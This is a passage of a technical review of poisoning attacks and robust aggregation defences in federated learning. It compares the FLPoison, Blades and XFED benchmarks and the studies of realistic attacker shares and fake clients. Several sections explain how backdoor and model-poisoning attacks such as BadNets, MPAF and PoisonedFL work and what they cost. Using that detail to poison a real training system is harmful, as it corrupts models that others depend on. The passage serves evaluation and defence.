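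Full participation also rules out attacks in which malicious clients wait for a favourable round. *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* (2023) tests one such attack, called shift-back. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) explains that the malicious clients wait until they are a majority of the clients picked, then send the update that would return the model to its starting point. The test had 15 honest and 5 malicious clients, so the malicious clients could never have been a majority under full participation. With only some clients picked each round, no robust rule in the test withstood the attack without clipping.

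Running time is one reason simulations stay small. In *Blades*, a round took 4.5 seconds with 64 clients and 34.5 seconds with 512. At those speeds, 2,000 rounds take about 2.5 and 19 hours, and a benchmark needs hundreds of such runs.

*Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026), which proposes a method for banks and hospitals, again uses the small design of 20 simulated clients, 5 of them malicious. Its only attack reverses each malicious update and doubles it, which the paper calls a strong test. If malicious and honest clients compute similar updates before the attack, the plain average is (15 − 10) / 20, or a quarter, of the honest average. It still points in the right direction, so even a server with no defence would mostly just learn more slowly.

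## The FLPoison benchmark of 17 defences and 15 attacks

Li and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks, so their results do not show whether a rule that protects accuracy also stops a backdoor. In *SoK*, Zhang and colleagues tested both kinds of attack against the same defences and released the software as FLPoison. They combined 15 attacks, 17 defences, two datasets, two training algorithms and two data splits, which makes 2,040 settings.

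### The grid and its settings

The benchmark trains LeNet-5, a small network, on MNIST and the larger ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The algorithms are FedSGD and FedOpt with a server learning rate of 1, which Li and colleagues call FedAvg. Clients' data are either IID or non-IID with an alpha of 0.5, and every client takes part in every round. Clients train with batches of 64 images, a learning rate of 0.01 and a momentum of 0.9.

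The published settings indicate 24 malicious clients among 50 on MNIST and 4 among 20 on CIFAR-10. The large share on MNIST addresses Zhang and colleagues' objection that Shejwalkar and colleagues, who found simple defences sufficient, had tested only small numbers of malicious clients.

Eight attacks are model poisoning: Gaussian noise, sign flipping, ALIE, IPM, Fang, Min-Max, Min-Sum and Mimic. The other seven aim at a particular wrong output:

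- Label flipping relabels training examples as a class the attacker chose.
- BadNets adds a trigger to 20 of the 64 images in each batch and changes their labels.
- DBA splits the trigger into pieces and gives each malicious client one piece.
- The edge-case attack uses rare inputs, such as digits from old Swedish documents, in place of a trigger.
- Model replacement multiplies a backdoored update so that it survives averaging.
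- Alternating minimisation switches between training the backdoor and making the update look normal.
- Neurotoxin changes only parameters that honest clients rarely change.

Zhang and colleagues group all seven attacks as data poisoning, although in the last five listed the attacker can also tamper with training or the update. Their data-poisoning results are therefore mostly about backdoors.

Thirteen of the defences are rules already described. The other four are Auror, FoolsGold, CRFL and DeepSight. In Auror, the server splits clients into two groups by their values for a few informative parameters and keeps the larger group. FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble each other too closely over many rounds. CRFL combines clipping with random noise. In DeepSight, the server examines each client's model to infer what kind of data produced it, and this took 1.71 million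 times as long as plain averaging.

Zhang and colleagues followed each method's original settings as closely as they could. This is reasonable, but it carries over any mistakes in the originals, and *BackFed*, a benchmark of backdoor attacks, reports bugs in the official code for several attacks. Zhang and colleagues do not say how many times they ran each experiment, so each result may come from a single run.

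FLPoison's CIFAR-10 models also seem undertrained. The learning rate drops by a factor of 100 halfway through training, and under FedSGD on IID data the defences average only 74.7% accuracy without an attack. In *Blades*, a smaller ResNet reached 86% with plain averaging, even though 10% of clients were running the ALIE attack.

### Average results

The table gives each defence's average accuracy under model poisoning and the average attack success rate under data poisoning, both in percent. A good defence has high accuracy and a low attack success rate.

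| Defence | Accuracy, MNIST | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | 92.0 | 72.0 | 18.8 | 46.3 |
| DnC | 83.3 | 69.8 | 53.2 | 17.6 |
| Norm bounding | 77.9 | 65.4 | 75.6 | 54.5 |
| FLAME | 76.6 | 67.4 | 22.2 | 17.9 |
| SignGuard | 74.2 | 65.6 | 33.6 | 37.3 |
| Auror | 73.8 | 55.8 | 42.1 | 26.5 |
| Median | 72.5 | 68.8 | 42.4 | 54.5 |
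| FoolsGold | 70.3 | crashed | 47.9 | crashed |
| CRFL | 68.9 | 51.4 | 76.0 | 63.4 |
| Centered clipping | 66.8 | 61.9 | 74.1 | 59.8 |
| DeepSight | 66.3 | 52.9 | 35.7 | crashed |
| Plain average | 62.4 | 57.2 | 76.7 | 57.9 |
| Geometric median (RFA) | 59.5 | 66.8 | 62.5 | 51.7 |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1 | 61.8 | 69.2 | 62.2 |
| Krum | 58.4 | 60.2 | 29.1 | 9.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2 | 64.6 | 32.5 | 8.6 |
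| Bulyan | 56.4 | 63.0 | 27.8 | 11.3 |
| Bucketing, then Krum | 38.5 | 41.1 | 81.2 | 63.1 |

FLTrust and DnC have the highest accuracy on both datasets. The ranking of the other defences differs considerably between the two. Six robust rules are less accurate than plain averaging on MNIST, but five of those six are more accurate than it on CIFAR-10.

The accuracy averages almost certainly include the run with no attacker. On MNIST under FedSGD with IID data, the average accuracies across defences for the eight attacks have a mean of 75.5%. The published averages for each defence in that setting have a mean of 77.9%, which matches the result of counting the no-attack run as a ninth attack. The other settings fit similarly. Including the no-attack run raises the averages of weak defences most. If plain averaging reached about 95% on MNIST without an attack, its average over the eight attacks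 alone would be 58% instead of 62.4%, while FLTrust's would hardly change.

Mimic dilutes the averages further, because it lowers mean accuracy on MNIST only from 95.1% to 93.7%. Min-Max and Min-Sum are close variants of one attack, so the averages count that attack twice.

### Different malicious shares on the two datasets

The two accuracy columns differ in the share of malicious clients as well as in task difficulty. The share is 48% on MNIST and 20% on CIFAR-10, and 48% exceeds what several rules can tolerate even in theory. Krum needs more than 2M + 2 clients, which is 50 when M is 24, so a federation of 50 is one client short. Bulyan would need 99 clients.

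As with IPM, identical malicious updates lower one another's Krum scores, and here only one of the 24 neighbours counted in each malicious update's score is honest. Krum will then nearly always select a malicious update, and only that update is applied to the model. *Dynamic Meta-Layer Aggregation for Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2026) leaves Krum out of its tests of untargeted attacks because, in its experiments, one wrong selection could reduce accuracy to nearly zero.

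The benchmark tested bucketing outside its limits on both datasets. With buckets of two, only about 7 of the 25 buckets on MNIST would contain no malicious client. On CIFAR-10, the condition 2M + 2 < K/s becomes 10 < 10, which is false. Larger buckets would make both problems worse. Bucketing's last place is therefore weak evidence against using it in a federation with few attackers.

The trimmed mean scored 13 points below the median on MNIST, probably because the server trimmed too few values. With 50 values, dropping 24 from each end leaves the middle two, whose average is the median.

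The share of malicious clients also changes the attacks. ALIE's formula gives a shift of 1.43 standard deviations for 24 attackers among 50 clients, but only 0.16 for 4 among 20. On IID CIFAR-10 under FedSGD, mean accuracy was 74.4% under ALIE and 74.7% without an attack. Zhang and colleagues attribute the small difference to ALIE adapting poorly to different datasets and recommend tuning the shift by hand, but the numbers of clients and attackers alone would explain a small shift. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026) points out that with one attacker among four or six hospitals, the formula gives a shift of zero, so the attacker sends the exact average.

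Zhang and colleagues varied the malicious share separately, on MNIST, using noise, sign flipping and the Fang attack. As the share rose from 10% to 48%, Krum's accuracy fell by about 35 points and FLAME's by about 20, while FLTrust and DnC each lost about 1 point. Krum's 58.4% on MNIST therefore mainly shows how it performs when nearly half the clients are malicious. Khan and colleagues call MNIST intrinsically robust, which seems right for small malicious shares but clearly not for one this large.

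The share of malicious clients also matters for the most pessimistic conclusion in *SoK*, that almost no defence is robust on non-IID data. On non-IID MNIST, FLTrust is indeed the only defence whose accuracy averages near 90%. On non-IID CIFAR-10 under FedOpt, however, accuracy averages about 73% without an attack, and under attack it averages 75.4% for DnC, 72.8% for SignGuard, 71.5% for Multi-Krum, 71.0% for the median and 56.8% for plain averaging. With a fifth of clients malicious and an alpha of 0.5, several ordinary rules lose little or no accuracy on average.

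### Backdoors change the order

Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan rank near the bottom for accuracy under model poisoning on MNIST, but they are among the best at stopping targeted attacks, with the three lowest attack success rates on CIFAR-10. Norm bounding ranks third on the same MNIST accuracy measure. Its designers meant it to stop backdoors, yet its attack success rate of 75.6% is only slightly better than the 76.7% of plain averaging.

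Krum probably does well because clients with poisoned data do not send identical updates. Each trains on its own images, so its update is about as scattered as an honest one but is also shifted towards the backdoor, which puts it farther from its neighbours. More recent tests in *LiBRA* (2026) support this. With two malicious clients, Krum and Multi-Krum excluded both in all 90 rounds examined for each of four data-poisoning attacks. Bulyan let at least one through in 24 of 90 rounds with a single-pixel trigger and in 5 of 90 with a nine-pixel trigger.

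The low attack success rates come with lower accuracy on non-IID data. Under FedSGD on non-IID CIFAR-10, Krum holds the attack success rate to 9.4%, but the model is only 44.6% accurate. The geometric median reaches 75.8% accuracy, but its attack success rate is 38.9%.

DnC has a success rate of 53.2% on MNIST and 17.6% on CIFAR-10, and a likely explanation is the share of updates that are malicious. DnC removes the updates farthest from the average along one direction. Suppose the honest and malicious updates form two tight groups a distance D apart.

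| Malicious share | Honest group's distance from the average | Malicious group's distance from the average |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (4 of 20) | 0.20 D | 0.80 D |
| 48% (24 of 50) | 0.48 D | 0.52 D |

When 20% of clients are malicious, their updates are plainly the outliers. At 48%, the honest and malicious groups are almost equally far from the centre, and a little noise is enough to make the server remove honest clients instead. Backdoor updates differ less from honest ones than most model-poisoning updates do, so noise would affect their detection more.

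FLTrust moves in the opposite direction, from 18.8% on MNIST to 46.3% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 test had fewer malicious clients, which should have made it easier for FLTrust, so something else about that test must be responsible. On both datasets, a client running BadNets still trains on 44 clean images in every batch of 64, so its update can agree fairly well with the server's and FLTrust can give it a substantial trust score. Because this is true of both datasets, it doesn't explain the difference between them.

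BadNets, a simple attack, had the highest average success rates, at 73.3% on MNIST and 74.2% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, alternating minimisation averaged only 5.1% and label flipping 9.1%. Attacks this weak lower the average attack success rate for every defence, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the more elaborate attacks depend heavily on their settings.

### One score for accuracy and backdoors

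Zhang and colleagues combine the two measures in a score they call targeted defence robustness:

score = (accuracy under attack / accuracy without attack) + 1 − attack success rate

The best possible value is normally 2, for a defence that loses no accuracy and lets no targeted input through. In the reported results, only FLAME and Multi-Krum reach about 1.75. The published tables do not list each defence's accuracy without an attack, but the average over all defences (95.1% on MNIST and 71.2% on CIFAR-10) is a good approximation.

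| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | 1.80 | 1.54 |
| FLAME | 1.78 | 1.77 |
| SignGuard | 1.67 | 1.60 |
| Multi-Krum | 1.65 | 1.87 |
| Krum | 1.64 | 1.78 |
| Bulyan | 1.64 | 1.80 |
| Median | 1.52 | 1.49 |
| DnC | 1.38 | 1.80 |
| Plain average | 1.18 | 1.32 |

FLAME is the only one of these defences that scores above 1.7 on both datasets. That makes it the safest choice against backdoors in this benchmark, although it isn't the best on either.

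The score gives equal weight to lost accuracy and successful backdoors. A defence that loses 20% of the model's accuracy but blocks every backdoor gets 1.8, the same as one that loses no accuracy but lets the backdoor work on 20% of triggered inputs. A bank that checks cheques might prefer the first defence, while a photo-sorting service might prefer the second.

A useless defence can score very well if the denominator is the defence's own accuracy without an attack, which is the natural reading of the formula. For example, if a server ignores every update on a ten-class task, the model keeps guessing at random. Its accuracy is 10% with or without an attack, and it gives the attacker's output about 10% of the time, so the defence scores 1 + 1 − 0.1 = 1.9, higher than any defence in the benchmark achieved overall. Dividing by the accuracy of an undefended, unattacked model would avoid this,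 because the same defence would then score about 1.0.

### Averages hide the worst case

An attacker who knows the defence will choose the attack that works best against it, so a defence's worst result matters more than its average. Zhang and colleagues publish averages over attacks and over defences, but no table of each attack against each defence, so readers cannot rank the defences by worst case from the published figures.

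These averages are consistent with very different worst cases. On non-IID MNIST under FedSGD, DnC averages 66.1%. It could have scored about 66% in all nine runs, or about 95% in six and 10% in three. Even FLTrust's average of 88.3% in that setting would fit eight runs at 98% and one that collapsed to about 10%.

*XFED* (2026) reports results separately for each attack, so readers can see how much the choice of attack matters. It introduces an attack in which malicious clients do not coordinate, and compares two versions of it with older attacks. The table covers a task with 100 clients and a three-layer network, where every rule reaches 72 to 75% accuracy without an attack. For each rule, it lists the average and largest impact, in points, of the seven attacks that were tested on all eight rules.

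| Rule | Average impact | Largest impact |
|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | 5.8 | 8.8 |
| Multi-Krum | 9.9 | 17.5 |
| FreqFed | 28.8 | 68.3 |
| Median | 29.9 | 37.1 |
| Centered clipping | 30.6 | 68.9 |
| SignGuard | 30.6 | 68.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 33.9 | 43.4 |
| Plain average | 46.4 | 72.2 |

FLTrust and Multi-Krum lead both on average and in the worst case. For defences in the middle of the table, the average is a poor guide to the worst case. The median, centered clipping and SignGuard are within a point of each other on average, but the median's worst loss is about 31 points smaller. The trimmed mean ranks next to last by average but fourth by worst case.

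SignGuard loses about 3 or 4 points to three of the seven attacks and at least 34 to each of the others. It would rank near the top in a benchmark that included more attacks like those three. The median's losses are more even, so its average depends less on which attacks the researchers choose.

Multi-Krum's second place also contrasts with its MNIST result in FLPoison, where it ranked below plain averaging. With 24 attackers among 50 clients, a server that relies on close neighbours has almost no margin for error and is unlikely to match *XFED*'s results.

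### What FLTrust's lead measures

FLTrust needs a root dataset, and FLPoison gives the server one with the same distribution as the clients' training data, which is close to the best case for FLTrust. The server can use this dataset to estimate roughly which direction an honest update should take, and attackers cannot change that estimate even when they make up nearly half of the clients. The other rules have to estimate the direction from the clients' updates, 48% of which may be malicious.

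A comparison with DnC, which has no such data, shows where the advantage lies. The table gives average accuracy under model poisoning, in percent.

| Setting | FLTrust | DnC |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FedSGD, IID | 95.4 | 95.1 |
| MNIST, FedSGD, non-IID | 88.3 | 66.1 |
| MNIST, FedOpt, IID | 93.3 | 97.6 |
| MNIST, FedOpt, non-IID | 90.8 | 74.5 |
| CIFAR-10, FedSGD, IID | 75.4 | 75.2 |
| CIFAR-10, FedSGD, non-IID | 69.3 | 52.3 |
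| CIFAR-10, FedOpt, IID | 72.7 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10, FedOpt, non-IID | 70.8 | 75.4 |

DnC is ahead in three of the four FedOpt settings. FLTrust leads overall because it wins three non-IID settings by 16 to 22 points. This is consistent with the theoretical limit on rules that use only the updates.

The results give a server with a suitable root dataset good reason to use FLTrust against untargeted attacks. They show less about whether FLTrust is the best use of that data. The server could also use it to test candidate models each round, as Eslami Abyane and colleagues did, but FLPoison includes no such defence. The main results also do not cover a root dataset that lacks some of the clients' classes, which is the more likely problem in practice.

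### Defences that crashed

FoolsGold produced no results on CIFAR-10, and DeepSight produced none there under data poisoning. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to settings that do not adapt to a new task. A defence that stops working when the dataset changes is inconvenient, but a crash does not show how well the defence would resist attacks after proper tuning.

FoolsGold's other results suggest that the question is worth asking. On non-IID MNIST under model poisoning, it averaged 81.1% with FedSGD, second only to FLTrust, but 41.5% with FedOpt. In *XFED*'s experiment, it ran normally and lost less than 5 points under Min-Sum and Min-Max, a smaller loss than FLTrust's, but it lost 56 points under one version of *XFED*'s own attack.

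### Why DnC succeeds here and fails in *Blades*

In *Blades*, DnC failed on Fashion MNIST under FedAvg when only 5% of clients flipped signs. In FLPoison, it averages 97.6% on IID MNIST under the equivalent algorithm, with 48% of clients malicious. That average covers nine runs, including one with sign flipping. DnC did not collapse in that run, since it needed at least 78% there to reach the average even if it scored 100% in the other eight.

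| Setting | *Blades* | FLPoison |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Fashion MNIST | MNIST |
| Malicious clients | 3 of 60 | 24 of 50 |
| Local steps per round | 20 | 5 |
| Local learning rate | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Client momentum | only in a separate test | 0.9 |
| Where the attacker flips the sign | at every local step | on the finished update |

The last row is probably the most important. In FLPoison, the malicious client trains normally and then reverses its update. On IID data, honest updates under FedOpt point in similar directions, so the reversed ones point roughly the opposite way. Updates then vary most along the line joining the two groups, which is the line DnC looks for. In *Blades*, the malicious updates may point in different directions, so a search along one line can miss some of them.

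The step sizes make this difference larger. Multiplying the number of local steps by the learning rate gives 2 for *Blades* and 0.05 for FLPoison, so a malicious client in *Blades* can move its model about 40 times as far in a round, before allowing for momentum or the size of the gradients. The count of five steps for FLPoison follows the pseudocode in *SoK*, where a local epoch uses a single batch. If an epoch were a full pass through a client's data, the gap would shrink to about a factor of two.

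Client momentum may help DnC as well, as it did against ALIE in *Blades*, though that is only indirect evidence about sign flipping.

Nobody seems to have changed these settings one at a time, so we can only guess at their relative importance. The obvious experiment is to run both versions of sign flipping in the same software. Until then, FLPoison's result is evidence that DnC works against reversed updates, but it gives little reason to trust DnC against clients that train in the wrong direction throughout.

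### Do the benchmarks agree on a ranking?

Six rules appear in both FLPoison and Li and colleagues' 2023 study. Both tested them on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients and similar shares of malicious clients (20% and 25%). The table ranks the rules by average accuracy under model poisoning in two settings.

| Rule | IID with local steps, 2023 study | IID with local steps, FLPoison | Non-IID FedSGD, 2023 study | Non-IID FedSGD, FLPoison |
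|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 | 2 | 5= | 2 |
| Trimmed mean | 2 | 5 | 5= | 3 |
| Krum | 3 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Geometric median | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Centered clipping | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Plain average | 6 | 6 | 1 | 5 |

A rank correlation is 1 when two orders match, −1 when one reverses the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. It is 0.54 for the IID setting and −0.33 for the non-IID setting. These numbers are rough because they are based on only six rules, but they don't support applying one benchmark's non-IID ranking to the other.

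The difference in data split is the most likely cause. With the median and the trimmed mean, accuracy fell to chance level in the 2023 study, where alpha was 0.1, but these defences discard much less useful information at FLPoison's alpha of 0.5. The two studies also used different networks and different sets of attacks.

DnC ranks above the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median overall in both FLPoison and *Blades*. Li and colleagues also tried bucketing and centered clipping in *Blades* and reported, without giving figures, that neither matched the other rules. FLPoison's results are similar, with bucketing last and centered clipping in the lower half for accuracy. FLPoison does not include ClippedClustering, which led both of Li and colleagues' comparisons, so it does not test that result.

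No later paper appears to have rerun FLPoison's full grid or disputed its figures. *ByzFL* (2025), another library for testing attacks and defences, names *Blades* as the closest earlier work. *ByzFL* lets researchers apply attacks and robust rules directly to lists of numbers without training a model, which would be convenient for checking whether two benchmarks implement the same rule identically.

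Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) later criticised this style of experiment in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*. They argue that using a fixed group of attackers in every round and making 20 to 50% of clients malicious both exaggerate what a real attacker can do. FLPoison does both. They also found that several attacks that looked consistently strong in such experiments became unstable or visibly reduced the model's ordinary accuracy under more practical conditions, so they recommend tracking an attack's success over time as well as in the final round.

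## Simulations with the numbers of real deployments

In FLPoison, 20 to 48% of the clients are malicious, and all clients send an update in every round. In 2021, Shejwalkar and colleagues concluded that very little of the danger from poisoning would remain with numbers closer to those of a real deployment, and that norm bounding is enough to deal with what remains. Two of the four authors worked at Google, which runs one of the largest federations.

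### How many phones an attacker could control

Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations. In well-known attacks, researchers assumed that up to 25% of clients were malicious, which for Gboard would mean 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue for assuming that at most 0.1% of clients have poisoned data (a million phones) and at most 0.01% send altered updates (100,000 phones).

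The limit for altered updates is lower because the attacker has to gain and keep control of each phone. The attacker could buy phones for about $25 each, or $2.5 million for 100,000, and unlock their software. Alternatively, they could rent access to a network of hijacked phones or exploit a popular app. They must then evade Android's malware scanner and tampering checks, and employ engineers to keep up with changes to the app. Anyone with that much control could make money more directly by stealing passwords or demanding ransoms. An insider at the company behind the app might reach far more phones, but would probably control the server as well, in which case no aggregation rule would help.

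These limits are expert judgement, drawn from published descriptions of federated systems and discussions at a Google workshop in 2020 rather than from a count of compromised phones. They suit large federations better than small ones, because an attacker pays per phone. Shejwalkar and colleagues count federations of 1,000 clients or more as cross-device. An attacker who added 100 bought phones to 1,000 honest ones would control 9% of the clients for $2,500.

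### Plain averaging and random selection

Shejwalkar and colleagues divided three public datasets among many clients, with an alpha of 1. FEMNIST contains letters and digits grouped by writer, and Purchase contains shopping records. The table gives the percentage accuracy of plain averaging, taken from the paper's introduction.

| Dataset | Clients | Drawn per round | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% | Model poisoning, 0.01% |
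|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 50 | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 25 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 25 | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

The results section gives different figures for FEMNIST. Accuracy without an attack is 82.3%, and data poisoning lowers it by about 5 points and model poisoning by about 2, which reverses which attack does more damage. The discrepancy matters because a loss of 2 points would support the conclusion that plain averaging is highly robust in practice, while a loss of 10 would not. The CIFAR-10 result also needs some caution, because 0.01% of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client, so that experiment cannot have used a fixed group of malicious clients.

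Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the small losses to the random selection of clients. If 0.01% of clients are malicious and the server draws 50 per round, a round has a 0.5% chance (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰) of including at least one malicious client. The chance grows with the number of clients drawn. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* puts that number at 50 to 5,000 for phones.

| Clients drawn per round | 0.01% malicious | 0.1% malicious | 1% malicious |
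|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.5% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63.2% | almost 100% |
| 5,000 | 39.3% | 99.3% | almost 100% |

If the server has a 0.5% chance of picking a malicious client in each round of 50 clients, it has a 92% chance of picking at least one over 500 rounds. Against plain averaging, the attacker can multiply the malicious update by a huge number, such as 10²⁰. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that the model learns nothing more once the server has picked one such client.

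The reported losses can still be small even if the model later collapses, because the score comes from its best round. The first malicious client arrives after 200 rounds on average, so the model has time to learn before then. An operator who tests every version of the model could return to the one from round 199, but doing so is already a defence, and another malicious client would probably arrive soon. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a server needs no defence.

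Random selection helps robust rules more, since they can tolerate a few malicious clients in a round. If 1% of clients are malicious and the server draws 50, a round in which half of them are malicious will practically never happen. If 20% are malicious and the server draws only 10, at least half are malicious in 3.3% of rounds. Drawing 50 reduces this to about two rounds in a million. Otsuka and colleagues store old momentum to withstand such rounds, but a server that can draw more clients may not need to.

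### Norm bounding against costlier rules

A rule for everyday use must also work well when nobody attacks. The table shows percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients and no attack.

| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 86.6 |
| Norm bounding | 86.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 86.6 |
| Multi-Krum | 86.2 |
| DnC | 86.1 |
| Geometric median (RFA) | 84.6 |
| Median | 84.2 |
| Bulyan | 81.1 |
| CRFL | 64.1 |
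| Krum | 46.9 |

Krum probably scores low because it changes the model using one client's update at a time, and each client has only about 50 images. The trimmed mean matches plain averaging, probably because it trimmed nothing when there were no attackers, as in Li and colleagues' 2023 study.

Shejwalkar and colleagues attacked three of the robust rules: norm bounding, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean. In their strongest attack, a malicious client trains its model to do worse on real data, then scales the update to the length that does the most damage under the server's rule. When the rule is norm bounding, the attacker knows the bound and sends an update of exactly that length.

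With up to 1% malicious clients, the rules lost less than 1 percentage point of accuracy in most settings. With 10%, the trimmed mean lost more than norm bounding on FEMNIST and about as much on CIFAR-10. Norm bounding also needs much less computation than Multi-Krum, which requires the server to compare about 12.5 million pairs of updates in a round with 5,000 phones.

A short calculation explains why norm bounding works at small shares. If the bound is B and the server averages n updates, one malicious client can contribute at most B/n. If a share m of all clients is malicious, an average round includes mn of them. The attacker's average push per round is therefore at most

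mn × B/n = m × B

If a defence limits each update to length B, the expected shift that compromised clients can cause in the average each round is at most a ten-thousandth of B when they make up 0.01% of all clients, and a fifth of B when they make up 20%. The number of clients drawn cancels out. Shejwalkar and colleagues likewise found that this number had no noticeable effect, except for model poisoning against plain averaging, which doesn't limit the length of updates.

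Shejwalkar and colleagues also ran training for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% malicious clients, because the effects of small malicious updates can accumulate. At that share, a malicious client takes part in roughly 120 rounds if the server draws 25 clients per round, or 240 if it draws 50. The attack did not reduce accuracy under Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, but accuracy under norm bounding fell by a little under 5 points. The rules that need more computation therefore protected better over a long run. The loss under norm bounding also matters by the paper's own standard, which counts a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% as significant.

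For data poisoning, they recommend limiting how much data each client may train on. An average FEMNIST client has about 20 examples, but their attacker used 20,000. With batches of ten and five passes, the attacker takes 10,000 local steps instead of 10, which produces a much longer update. They consider 100 times the average a realistic maximum, and within that limit data poisoning had a negligible effect on the robust rules. The training software on the phone can enforce the limit, since an attacker who only poisons data has not altered that software.

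All these results concern untargeted attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences, so their case for norm bounding does not extend to backdoors.

### Fake clients

Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator keeps out fake clients, such as simulated phones with no real user. They argue that an operator who lets in millions of fake accounts should fix this before deploying federated learning. In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) examine what happens if fake clients do get in. Houmansadr co-wrote both studies.

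Fake clients are cheap because one computer can imitate many phones. Mozaffari and colleagues assume that an attacker can rent hijacked devices, such as traffic cameras or routers, for $1 each, and that one in 100 of them runs the target application. Getting 100 compromised clients with real data would therefore require renting 10,000 devices for $10,000, while 100 fake clients could run on any 100 devices, for $100. Both prices come from these assumptions, not from a survey of what attackers pay.

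A fake client has no real data, so the attacker does not know what honest updates look like. An attack called MPAF works without that knowledge. The attacker picks a random, useless model, and every fake client sends

λ × (useless model − current model)

where λ is a large number. This pulls the shared model towards the useless one.

Mozaffari and colleagues propose a stronger attack that combines compromised and fake clients. The attacker compromises a few real clients, trains an image generator on their data, and gives the generated images to the fake clients. The attacker can then estimate honest updates and work out how far a malicious update can differ from them. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy, in percent, for 1,000 original clients with 25 drawn per round.

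| Attacker's clients | Median, 20% malicious | Cost | Norm bounding, 10% malicious | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fake (MPAF) | 32.8 | $251 | 52.5 | $112 |
| 1 compromised, rest fake | 13.3 | $250 | 49.5 | $111 |
| 3 compromised, rest fake | 11.7 | $300 | 46.2 | $300 |
| 5 compromised, rest fake | 11.5 | $500 | 44.8 | $500 |
| All compromised | 10.6 | $20,000 | 41.7 | $10,000 |

Against the median, giving the attacker data from one real client lowers accuracy by almost 20 points. That client had only one picture of an aeroplane and none from three of the ten classes. The data adds no cost, because an attacker who rents 250 devices can expect to find real data on one of them. It makes less difference under norm bounding, probably because many update directions are harmful and the bound limits them all equally.

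To make up 10% of a federation, an attacker needs one fake client for every nine honest ones. That means 111 fake clients for a federation with 1,000 honest ones, but 111 million for Gboard, where the attacker would also have to pass Google's checks on devices. Fake clients are therefore a serious threat to small apps and to devices with weak identity checks, but much less of a threat to the largest federations. Simulating more phones doesn't by itself make the share of attackers realistic. *XFED*, for example, includes a test with 10,000 clients and 1% drawn per round, but up to 30% of the clients are malicious.

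### Attacks that push the same way for thousands of rounds

The 5,000-round test leaves open whether a more persistent attacker could do better. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, found that the malicious updates in earlier attacks partly cancel out across rounds, because a parameter pushed up in one round and down in the next ends up close to where it started. They trained a model on MNIST with a trimmed mean and measured the share of values in the malicious update that changed sign from one round to the next. This share was always above 35% under MPAF, and above 40% under the Fang attack for roughly the last 1,500 rounds.

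Their own attack, PoisonedFL, avoids this with fake clients that push the model in the same direction throughout training. The attacker sets this direction at the start by randomly picking plus or minus for every parameter. The attacker needs no real data, because moving a model far enough in almost any random direction ruins it.

The attacker still has to choose how far to push each parameter without knowing the server's rule. Fake clients receive the shared model, so the attacker can see how it changed in the previous round. The attacker subtracts an estimate of the fake clients' contribution from that change to estimate the honest clients' contribution, then gives its own pushes the same relative sizes across the parameters.

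The attacker also checks whether the last 50 rounds moved the model in the chosen direction. In a model with 10,000 parameters, about 5,000 would match the chosen signs by chance, and 5,117 or more would match only about 1% of the time. If the count is lower, the server is probably rejecting the malicious updates, so the attacker multiplies the size of the push by 0.7.

By default, the experiments have 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones, and the server selects 10% of clients each round. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent. The attacker in the Fang column knows the aggregation rule and every genuine client's update, while the MPAF and PoisonedFL attacks use neither.

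| Rule | No attack | Fang | MPAF | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 65.8 | 27.9 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Norm bounding | 65.0 | 42.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 65.3 | 50.0 | 32.3 | 10.0 |
| Median | 65.5 | 48.0 | 39.0 | 10.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 65.3 | 55.6 | 65.2 | 10.0 |
| FLTrust | 65.2 | 66.6 | 66.0 | 11.2 |
| FLAME | 62.5 | 62.1 | 63.0 | 19.9 |

PoisonedFL reduced the model's accuracy to roughly chance level under every rule except FLAME. With only 60 fake clients, it still defeated every defence tested except Multi-Krum and FLAME. Xie and colleagues could detect the fake clients by the constant signs of their updates until the attacker flipped about 8% of the signs at random each round.

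The apparent contradiction between these results and those of Shejwalkar and colleagues probably comes mostly from the share of malicious clients. If there are 20 fake clients for every 100 real ones, and all the fake ones send a value above the honest range, the overall median moves to the 60th percentile of the honest values, about 0.25 standard deviations above the honest median. With 0.1% malicious clients, the average shift is about 0.001 standard deviations, roughly 200 times smaller, while honest clients correct the model just as strongly.

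Xie and colleagues tested no ratio of fake to genuine clients below 1%, which is ten times Shejwalkar and colleagues' limit for poisoned data and about a hundred times their limit for altered updates. The 5,000-round test used attacks that change direction each round, so their effects may have partly cancelled out. Neither study ran PoisonedFL with 0.1% malicious clients for thousands of rounds, which would be the most informative test for a federation like Gboard.

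### When the clients are institutions

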